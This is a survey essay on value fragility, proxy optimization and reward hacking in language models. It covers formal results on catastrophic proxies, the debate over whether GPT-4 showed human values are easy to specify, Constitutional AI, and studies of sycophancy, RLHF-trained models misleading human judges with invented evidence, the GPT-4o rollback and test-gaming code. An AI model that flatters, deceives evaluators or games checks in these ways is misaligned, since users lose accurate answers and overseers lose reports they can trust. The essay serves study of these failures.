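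χ² divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare, extreme behaviour. The heavy-tailed case in the last row of the table above has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 but a χ² of about 100 million. A penalty on χ² would therefore rule out a policy that a KL penalty would barely penalize.

The guarantee applies only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy wouldn't do. For other behaviour, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be. Liu and colleagues trained agents to maximize the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In five test environments, these agents had better worst-case results than ones trained with the earlier χ² penalty. Like a quantilizer, this approach doesn't require knowing which human values the proxy omits, but it rules out good behaviour far from the reference policy.

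### One wrong state out of four

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how accurate a proxy must be to rule out disaster when a system can optimize without limit. A function f gives the human value of each state and g gives the agent's, both between 0 and 1. They call g *catastrophic* if the average human value approaches its minimum as optimization increases, whatever optimization method the agent uses.

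In their example, two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one train wastes time, and turning both causes a crash. The agent agrees with people about three of the four states but gives the crash the highest possible value. One simple model of optimization makes each state's probability proportional to eᵏᵍ, where k is the strength of optimization. If the four states start equally likely, the probabilities change as follows.

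| State | Human value | Agent's value | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | about 0% |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| Average human value | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.006 |

The theorem behind the example applies when the number of states is finite, people value some more than others, and no state has a perfect value of 1. If researchers can guarantee only that f and g disagree on at most a share β of the states, then a catastrophic g can pass their test if and only if

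β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

A single error can give the worst state the top value. Twenty switches have over a million possible states, so the researchers would have to rule out an error in every one of them.

If people regard some states as perfect, the test can be less strict. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and f takes at least three values, a catastrophic g must be wrong about at least 101 states. If it were wrong about fewer, some optimizer could still settle on a perfect state. The less strict test is useful for tasks with many equally good outcomes, though a g that passes it could still lead some optimizers to disaster.

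When states vary continuously and the researchers measure the disagreement between f and g by sampling, a catastrophic g exists however small a disagreement they allow. At the worst state, they can add a spike to g that is too thin for the sampling to detect reliably. A guarantee that f and g never differ by more than ε would be much better, since the state that maximizes g would then have an f value within 2ε of the best. But *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same research, considers this bound infeasible to guarantee because one small local change could violate it.

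Cross and colleagues also showed that including every human value may not be enough. Suppose a restaurant's agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do. It could still weight the number of meals so heavily that it sacrificed satisfaction completely. In general, if the possible states are bounded, an agent that cares about all the right attributes can reduce human value to η or lower if and only if some state has a value that low and offers no way to improve one attribute without reducing another. Conveying human values therefore includes conveying how people trade them off, at least to a system that will optimize without limit.

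### Fragile under extreme optimization

These results are about what Yudkowsky called the fragility of value. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that extremal Goodhart was the closest thing he had seen to a formal argument for it. In that argument, extreme optimization breaks the correlation between two similar utility functions, so the outcome that scores highest on one could score no better than a random outcome on the other.

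Carlsmith pointed out that this does not prove that a utility function has to be exactly right, even under "extreme and unchecked optimization pressure". That would also require an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument as stated also sets no limit on how similar the two sets of values can be, so it might apply to two people as well as to a person and a machine. For example, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Anyone who finds that implausible needs to explain why differences between people are less dangerous.

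In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith accepted for the sake of argument that a system optimizing slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would lead to a nearly worthless world. But he denied that AI developers need to build such a system. They could instead build one that follows instructions and rejects options for seizing power, and he expected this approach to tolerate more error.

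He compared recognizing a cat with creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat may be good enough for sorting photographs, because nobody is searching for the images it gets most wrong. Using honesty to rule out certain actions is more like sorting. The AI checks whether an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, so small mistakes in its concept of honesty may not matter.

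This is a good reason not to apply theorems about unlimited maximization directly to every AI system. But an AI that still strongly pursues a goal may search for a harmful action that its rules happen to allow, and its rules would then have to withstand that optimization. Carlsmith acknowledged this problem. He also asked for an argument that slightly wrong standards for following instructions would usually lead to catastrophe, and said he had not seen one comparable to the argument about long-term goals.

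### What researchers would have to measure

None of these theorems establishes how hard real AI systems optimize. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper and the agent in Cross and colleagues' paper optimize without limit, whereas developers stop training at some point. Neth notes that predicting how soon a proxy fails requires assumptions about the path optimization takes. For example, the recommendation service is worth 20 at one point along its path and 14.1 at the end, so even a correct theorem about the end is not enough for its owners to decide whether to switch it off today.

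The theorems also do not establish how the errors of real rewards are distributed. Kwa and colleagues' test sequences had more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to search, so their method could have missed extreme errors. The guarantee for correlated proxies requires an estimate of the correlation r, which researchers can get only by measuring the true reward on at least some of the reference policy's behaviour.

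Cross and colleagues' result does not give the probability that training produces a catastrophic proxy. They expected most natural proxies that passed a strict test to be well aligned, and admitted that their own example, a thin spike, was not a natural proxy. Assuming that training favors simple functions is not enough to estimate the probability, because measuring simplicity by program length requires choosing a programming language. In this setting, that choice can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. A useful estimate would have to start from the functions that an actual training process tends to learn.

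## 2019 to 2026: did language models show that human values are easy to specify?

### Faces without nostrils

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, asked what kinds of error training tends to produce. She observed that in the usual examples of fragile values, somebody writes down what matters and leaves out something like boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. Machine learning systems trained on many faces also make errors, but most of the faces they generate look a lot like real ones. Grace expected a system that learned about human flourishing from examples to come similarly close.

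Grace also questioned the assumption that one AI would suddenly take over and keep its values forever. If AI became influential gradually, people could go on modifying it, and the outcome would depend on whether its errors did damage faster than people corrected them. She thought this was an empirical question that hardly anyone had analysed.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University, also expected gradual change. In the Future of Humanity Institute interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), he suggested that the range of tasks AI systems can do, the time horizons they act on and their independence might all increase smoothly. He also doubted that engineers could build a very capable system and only then discover that it had the wrong goal. For example, a household robot rewarded only for removing dust might rip open the sofa cushions and throw away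 dusty valuables. Its developers could not sell it as a good cleaner, so they would have to improve the reward before they had a capable robot.

This is a good argument about failures that show up early, but it is weaker for a machine like the one in Yudkowsky's 2003 objection to Hibbard, which pleases everyone until it is powerful enough to replace them with mannequins.

Grace returned to faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Nate Soares of MIRI answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". In the discussion that followed, someone pointed out that an image generator turns random numbers into pictures, and that setting those numbers to their most probable values gives a normal face. The reply was that Soares probably had a different procedure in mind, which searches for the image that an image-judging network scores highest.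 Such searches often find patterns that people would never call a face.

Generating typical faces tests how much a network has learned about faces, and the results suggest it has learned a great deal. Searching for the highest score is a way to find the network's mistakes, so it tests whether what the network learned can withstand optimization. Grace's comparison is therefore evidence against the value-capture claim, at least for faces, but it has almost no bearing on the robustness claim.

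Ronny Fernandez, another participant, noticed a further difference between faces and values. People are essentially perfect at recognizing a human face, but they can be wrong about whether a possible future is good. They might therefore label some plans in the training data as wonderful when the plans are awful, and a network that learned those labels perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

### Adversaries and molecular smiles

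In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) replied to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had called for a "security mindset". Experts in computer security assume that an attacker will find any flaw they leave. Pope argued that machine learning is more like the many fields that manage without this assumption, including child-rearing, which he considered an important comparison. A system in training doesn't face adversaries the way a computer network does, though its users may attack it later.

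The experiments by Gao and colleagues count partly against Pope. The language models were not trying to defeat the reward model, but optimization selected whatever answers scored highest, including those that scored well because of the reward model's errors. A reward can therefore need protection even when nobody is attacking it. But the experiments also partly support Pope, because the quality of the answers improved considerably before it fell. Developers who stopped optimizing before the decline would have gotten good results without a security mindset.

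Pope also denied that a system trained to predict things would try to make the world more predictable. He argued that such a system can predict well without having prediction as a goal, just as people see well without making good eyesight a long-term goal. If he is right, a flaw at the extreme end of a reward function may never matter, because the trained system isn't searching for the highest possible reward. But developers would then need another way to know what it is searching for, which is the problem of inner alignment.

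Other critics argued that language models had refuted *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post about an AI that might confuse smiling people with molecular smiley faces. A modern chatbot can easily explain why a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces would not make anyone happy. It learned this without labeled examples of such galaxies, from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss happiness, deception and what matters to them.

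The critics are right about the post's main practical worry, that a few labelled examples fit many different rules. Language models learn from far more data, and they evidently tend to learn concepts that resemble ours. But the post also objected that an AI could have a flawless concept of a smile and pursue nothing but smiles, and a chatbot's good understanding of smiles does not answer that objection.

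### What Barnett argued

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett made the most careful version of the case against the early arguments in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He attributed two separate beliefs to Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI: that it would be hard to specify an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and that it would be hard to make an AI care about maximizing that function.

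GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was well on the way to supplying the function. He expected developers to be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". He therefore thought the MIRI writers should accept that alignment was somewhat easier than they had thought.

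At the top of the post, he wrote that he was not saying MIRI had expected AIs to fail to understand human values. He also did not say that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that alignment as a whole was easy. He distinguished an AI's private understanding of human values from a function that people can use, since an AI that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 impressed him because it gave its judgements openly when people asked for them.

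Barnett also defended using an ordinary person's judgement as the standard. In the wishes essay, Yudkowsky had described the missing information as all the judgements "you would make", which suggests it is already in the wisher's brain. More recently, Yudkowsky had written that he wasn't asking for an AI with exactly human values, and that even getting one not to kill everybody was beyond current techniques. On Barnett's reading, demanding superhuman moral judgement would be a new and much higher standard.

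A reader called Linch restated Barnett's argument as a thought experiment. If somebody in 2000 had learned that a 100-line program could specify human values perfectly, they should have concluded that human values were less complex than they had feared, even though they would still have had to get an AI to follow the program. In 2023, Linch said, such a program more or less existed somewhere inside GPT-4, though it specified values only about as well as a thoughtful person could. Barnett accepted this summary but noted that he had made no claim about whether values are fragile. An AI with every human value except an objection to murder, for example, could still be catastrophic.

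The thought experiment also shows that the argument is weak evidence about complexity as Yudkowsky defined it, by the length of the shortest program. GPT-4 contains a description of roughly human judgement along with much else, so its size sets an upper limit on how long such a description has to be. Bensinger replied that this limit is not very informative, because GPT-4 has learned many complicated things. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but even GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A description of human values could fit in a small fraction of that and still be far too long for anyone to write down.

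Barnett more or less agreed. He wrote that the complexity argument shows only that machines must learn human values rather than have them coded by hand, which rules out "extremely naive approaches". His evidence therefore doesn't count against the weaker version of the value-capture claim, that values are hard to code by hand. It does count against the stronger version, that they are hard to convey by any means, because GPT-4 learned a good approximation of them from text and human feedback.

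### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of wishes mattered because developers have to get something into an AI's preferences by a process that nobody knows how to make reliable, and more can go wrong when that thing is more complicated.

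Complexity would matter here because each added detail is another chance for error. Suppose training transfers each yes-or-no detail of a preference correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. A preference with one detail then comes through intact 99% of the time, but one with 1,000 details does so only about 0.004% of the time, even if the AI can predict all 1,000. That low figure is alarming only if every error is serious, so Yudkowsky's argument still depends on values being fragile as well as complex.

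Yudkowsky compared better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need ball bearings if anyone could build it, but he argued that improving them should not make anyone much more hopeful about building it. He admitted that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4 and had not worded its older explanations to keep people who had seen GPT-4 from misreading them. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him, since he had explicitly denied saying that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand people.

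Another participant explained how a system might give sensible answers to moral questions without having a concept of value that developers could connect to a goal. In the example, a hypothetical computer predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer moral questions just as people do, but its workings would contain only particles. GPT-4 certainly doesn't work like this, and researchers have found many recognizable concepts inside language models. But the example shows that good answers alone don't establish that a model has a concept of value, so researchers have to look inside it.

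Bensinger expected beliefs to be easier to instil than preferences because "reality bites back" against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about economics too, so training it to be capable corrects both. Nothing similar pushes a capable system towards caring about people. A commenter objected that developers decide which errors training penalizes. If half of the training examples test whether a model behaves well, training penalizes the model as much for learning the wrong preferences as for learning false facts.

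Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose developers want it to make diamond, but which wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamond is currently the best way to be allowed to calculate pi, it would score as well in training as an AI that wanted diamond. The commenter thought that training would still refine a model's values step by step. For example, a model that had learned never to lie could learn from further correction that lying to Nazis is acceptable.

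Each of them has a point about a different kind of case. Training can correct mistakes that show up in the model's behaviour, and developers can keep adding finer examples, but training can't correct a difference in motive that hasn't yet affected behaviour. Neither point depends much on whether human values are complex, since Bensinger deliberately chose a simple goal, diamond.

Another argument in the thread was that a better understanding of the world might make every goal easier to learn, including the wrong ones. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that the system learns it. If the intended goal takes 60 bits and a rival takes 40, the rival is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. A model that knows more about the world might need only 30 bits for the intended goal and 10 for the rival, but the ratio would be the same.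 On this view, GPT-4 is good news only if its knowledge helps more with human values than with the alternatives.

### Phoning a friend

One reader summarized Barnett's position as the claim that a very short specification had been found, namely the program "now call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. Bensinger replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. He argued that nobody thinks this would solve a major part of alignment, so optimists need to explain what asking GPT-4 adds.

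Other readers found the comparison unfair. They said a person on the telephone would be slower than a superintelligent AI, would understand less of the situation, and would be impractical to consult about every decision. A language model built into the AI could use everything the AI already knew. One reader compared it to having an equally intelligent adviser plugged directly into your brain.

Another, more mundane answer is that training takes far more judgements than people can supply. A model that judges as well as a person, and does so millions of times at low cost, removes that obstacle. Bensinger mentioned this possible benefit when he asked what having such a model would add. Barnett replied that his post didn't argue that human-level moral reasoning would help with alignment, only that it had turned out easier to obtain than MIRI had suggested.

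Even so, Bensinger's comparison points to a real limit. Dialling a phone number is a short instruction only because there is a person at the other end, and "ask GPT-4" is short only because GPT-4 already exists. Neither instruction reduces the information that a complete specification would need, but someone who can refer to a good judge no longer has to write that information down. Yudkowsky had already tried to use this in 2004, when he proposed extrapolating people's wishes.

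### Values that hold up

Soares's reply was the closest to the robustness claim. He recalled telling researchers from another laboratory in 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's answers had not surprised him. He thought the difficult part of specifying values had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than deciding what to do in situations such as when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

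Soares strongly predicted a bad result if developers found GPT-4's internal concept of "moral" and had a much more powerful AI push the world as far as possible in that direction. He expected this however sensible GPT-4's answers had been. He remembered Yudkowsky making a similar point with an AI that is uncertain whether its goal is what people value or what they approve of. The AI can find out by building something that only looks good to people and seeing whether they rate it highly.

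Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which could discuss much subtler questions than whether to call an ambulance. He said that if ordinary people could single out concepts worth optimizing for, GPT-4 nearly could too. He asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people couldn't single out such concepts either, at least not directly. He said careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the AI at a process of human reflection instead of a list of values.

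He did make a prediction, though he considered it only loosely relevant. He did not expect a model trained only on text from 1990 or earlier to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He added that even a model that had this idea might be a poor substitute for people, because small errors in imitating human reflection could grow into large differences in its conclusions.

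The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection in terms of human feedback. He argued that GPT-4 had learned to give answers that people like when they judge quickly and with limited information. He thought these answers mostly matched common sense for now, but expected the problem of the literal-minded genie to return "from a different angle" once a far more powerful system optimized for such judgements.

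These replies concern whether a learned version of human values can withstand optimization. GPT-4's good answers are evidence about whether values are hard to convey, but they are little evidence about this, because when a person asks a model about a dilemma, nobody is searching through millions of outcomes for one that the model overrates. A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had tested how less ambitious rewards hold up under optimization, and the rewards failed when they were optimized hard enough.

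Barnett did not really dispute this. When another reader asked how his proposal would work, he agreed that developers might use a later model's judgements as a reward for training a more capable AI. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of producing roughly human-level AI that was safe enough. For superintelligent AI, he expected further problems, including "weird bugs" that might appear when a human-level specification of values was "optimized to the extreme". He hoped that millions of well-behaved human-level AIs could help with these problems.

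The reader pressed Barnett on what the trained AI would be trying to do. The AI might find a piece of text that makes the reward model give a high score to something obviously harmful. If the AI wants whatever the reward model would score highly in normal operation, it will use that text, since nobody has tampered with the reward model, but it won't if it wants to be helpful and honest. Barnett had said that he meant something like the first goal, but added that he might not have thought about it hard enough.

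By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Both accepted that language models judge ordinary cases well and that extreme optimization could expose the models' mistakes. Soares wrote that he didn't consider learning values "all that hard" if the indirect approach works, and he estimated that aiming an AI at any chosen target made up at least 80% of the difficulty. The two sides differed over how much could be achieved before optimization became extreme, and over what MIRI had said.

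### What the older texts say

Barnett's strongest quotation came from an Arbital article about AIs that defer to people while the AIs are uncertain. It describes the ideal solution as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". According to the article, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", but as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal that survived criticism. This strongly suggests that MIRI considered specification both important and unsolved.

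However, GPT-4 does not quite supply that function. It takes a description in words or a picture and returns something like an ordinary opinion. In the story of the Outcome Pump, GPT-4 would easily rate a rescue by a firefighter above a gas explosion, but the pump selects among physical futures. Somebody would first have to describe each future to GPT-4, and the description could leave out the detail that mattered.

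Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He pointed out that the AI in Yudkowsky's 2016 fable about a misspecified goal holds reasonable conversations in English, and that Soares wrote in the abstract of his paper on value learning that understanding the designers' intentions is not enough. He also conceded that the phrase "value specification" had been confusing. MIRI had adopted it in 2014 for the part of the problem that would remain once developers could reliably build an AI that maximized diamond, a part he called smallish but nontrivial.

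| Text | Relevant passage | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky to Hibbard, 2003 | The machine seems to work until it can replace people with mannequins | Soares's, because the failure appears only with greater power |
| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | The "real problem" is communicating the boundaries of categories like "good" | Barnett's |
| Bensinger's genie essay, 2013 | A mature machine understands human values but keeps the faulty goals its programmers gave it | Both, because the goals are misspecified and understanding does not repair them |
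| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Nobody can write out the operators' full intentions, and a machine that worked them out might not pursue them | Both |
| Arbital on deference, 2017 | A function that returned true value would probably solve the whole problem | Mostly Barnett's |
| Soares's talk at Google, 2017 | Developers could plausibly build a system that learns the concept of "value", but designing the learning process is critical work | Both |

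Bensinger said that the smiley-face example had always been about goals that work under weak optimization but fail under strong optimization, whether or not the AI is good at language. This fits the 2003 exchange and the end of *Magical Categories*, but most of that post is about how a learner classifies things as smiles.

The texts therefore support both Barnett's claim that MIRI's writers considered specification hard and those writers' claim that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. The critics also have a good point about timing, since Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

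That expectation mattered to the old argument because Bensinger assumed in his 2013 essay that programmers would have to choose an AI's goals while it was too immature to understand what they meant. GPT-4 understood much of what people meant while its developers could still retrain it, so they could use that understanding to shape its goals or those of its successors. This is a reason for optimism, although Bensinger denied that it solves a major part of the problem.

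In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. The essay was about how much information human values contain, which matters because an AI would have to want what they describe.

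Some readers rejected this account of the essay. In a later restatement, Barnett objected to the parable's role in a larger argument. For years, people had used it to argue that it is hard to state exactly what you want in a form that separates the good outcomes from all the bad ones, and he thought language models had made this much easier. He said he wasn't calling the parable itself false, and doubted that a parable could strictly be false.

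The essay partly supports both Yudkowsky and Barnett. Yudkowsky is right in his note that the pump neither understands nor misunderstands anything, and a reader who takes the story as a forecast about stupid AIs has missed its point. But nothing in the story is about making the pump *want* the right thing, because the pump applies exactly the function its owner enters. The owner's whole difficulty is writing that function. Barnett's reading is therefore closer to what happens in the story, and the larger argument that Yudkowsky describes in the note has to come from elsewhere.

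### Values written in plain English

While this dispute was going on, developers were already training models on written statements of values. Bai and colleagues (2022), a team at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests without needing people to label thousands of harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English and had a language model apply them. The training had two stages:

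1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
2. The model produces pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

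The principles were sentences, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. In 2001, Hibbard had objected that written laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply. A language model can make those judgements tolerably well, so a sentence can now replace what once seemed to need an endless list of cases. This works only because the model has already learned what people usually mean by harm. The method therefore shows that people can convey a good deal about their values in a few words to a system trained on enough text, but not that those values have a short description in Yudkowsky's sense.

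The experiment also showed over-optimization. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, some models became excessively harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. The principles required neither behavior. The reward model had learned the principles imperfectly, and further training exploited its errors, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. Writing the values in English made them easier to convey but did not make the resulting reward much safer to maximize.

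In January 2026, Anthropic published a far longer constitution for its model Claude. It combines a few absolute prohibitions with extensive explanations, because Anthropic generally preferred cultivating good judgement to listing rules for every situation. This approach resembles what Yudkowsky asked for in 2007, when he argued that no list of prohibitions could replace a person's standards of judgement. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2007, Anthropic could assume that Claude already understood most of those standards.

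Anthropic wrote a constitution for Claude but did not assume that Claude would adopt the values in it. The constitution prioritizes "broad safety" even over Claude's own ethical judgement. Broad safety mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic's stated reason is that training is imperfect and could leave Claude with mistaken values without anyone noticing. A developer confident that it had fully conveyed human values would have little need for this rule.

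*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) tested how well this sort of training carries over to new situations, using older Claude models. One test put a model in fictional dilemmas and recorded whether it misbehaved. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on this test to about zero. The training situations were very different from the test, where the model had to act instead of giving advice. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

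The researchers also tried training directly on cases that resembled the test. This improved the models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since training to raise the test scores made them a poor measure of what the researchers cared about. The models appear to have learned something more general from explanations and advice than from correct responses.

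This is better evidence against the stronger version of the value-capture claim than GPT-4's answers were, because the researchers measured what the models did as well as what they said. It is still limited evidence about robustness, because the test used situations that people had written in advance and did not include a powerful search for cases where the models' values would fail.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026 was less encouraging. In it, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a model can explain what its constitution requires in a new situation but does something else, its developers have taught it to understand the values without making it motivated by them, as Yudkowsky and Bensinger had warned. If the model's explanation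 is wrong as well, the values were harder to convey than Barnett thought. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the model what its constitution requires in the same unfamiliar situations in which they observe its behaviour.

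## 2023 to 2026: reward hacking in deployed language models and what it was taken to show

By 2023, companies usually turned raw language models into commercial chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to win human approval. While some researchers argued about whether language models had learned human values, others studied the effects of this training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divided RLHF's problems into *tractable* ones, which better versions of RLHF could address, and *fundamental* ones, which would require a different method.

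They thought many of the labellers' failings could be addressed, including carelessness, bias and not seeing enough of the situation. But they considered it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work badly and that a model can mislead them. They cited an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Casper and colleagues included both of the old claims in their list of fundamental problems. They wrote that optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking, that a reward function can hardly represent one person's values, and that no single function can represent a diverse society. They also credited RLHF with reducing reward hacking compared with rewards written by hand.

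### Answers that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in ways they don't want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked factual questions and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

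In another test, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the chatbots often went along with it. The researchers used only poems that every chatbot could attribute correctly when asked. The chatbots therefore had the relevant knowledge, but their training had not taught them to use it reliably.

To see whether human feedback might be responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's datasets. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed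 an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Optimization can greatly magnify a bias of six percentage points. Suppose people prefer the agreeable one of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, rather than 50%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should then score it about 0.24 higher. RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its optimum when the model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 11. A model that initially chose that answer half the time would then choose it 92% of the time.

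Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and sycophancy competes with the other qualities that the reward model scores highly. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made the same reward model less sycophantic by adding to its input a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. When they used this version to pick the best of many answers, the results were more truthful than those picked with the ordinary version. The reward model could therefore identify truthful answers better than its usual scores suggested.

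Later work suggested that the link between human feedback and sycophancy was less simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) re-examines three sets of human comparisons, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. On this evidence, human feedback favours agreement in some situations but does not teach flattery in general. Casper and colleagues had also noted that models show sycophancy before any RLHF, and that it was unclear how much RLHF added.

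### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and co-authors measured the gap between people's judgements and the truth, whereas Gao and colleagues' work on scaling laws had measured the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. Wen's team used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset, all with known correct answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and the researchers compared their verdicts on a model's answers before and after RLHF training. The study took 150 hours of human work.

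After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people ran.

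An example with invented numbers shows why such training can look successful. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve of 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If the model makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve of 64% of them, overall approval rises to 72% even though the model is correct no more often than before.

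The researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model, and they used reward signals that others considered standard. The result partly reflects the time limit, since people given an hour for each program would probably have caught more of the mistakes. But companies that need huge numbers of judgements have a strong reason to use quick feedback, and the tasks were easy enough that experts could establish the right answers in advance.

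### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the updated model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

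Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal gives 2 points to an honest answer and 1 to a flattering one, while the user ratings give the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 3. If the developers add the user ratings with a weight of w, the flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds one third.

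OpenAI released the model after automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Such a user trial cannot easily reveal sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

This was the clearest public case of a company optimizing for approval and getting something it didn't want. It is weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered its explanation only as a belief. The case also shows how quickly a company can correct a failure that millions of people can see.

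### Rewards that a program can check

By then developers were relying less on human approval for some kinds of training. In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the model's code on a set of tests. Researchers call training on the results of such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had avoided neural reward models when training its reasoning model R1-Zero because they may suffer from reward hacking during large-scale training.

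An automated checker is not affected by fatigue or flattery, but it rewards any output that passes its checks. For example, if a sorting program is tested on only three particular lists, a program that stores those three sorted lists will pass even if it cannot sort anything. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematics, where a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a correct guess with invented reasoning as much credit as a valid derivation. They argue that replacing human labellers with AI judges doesn't solve the problem, since a model can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

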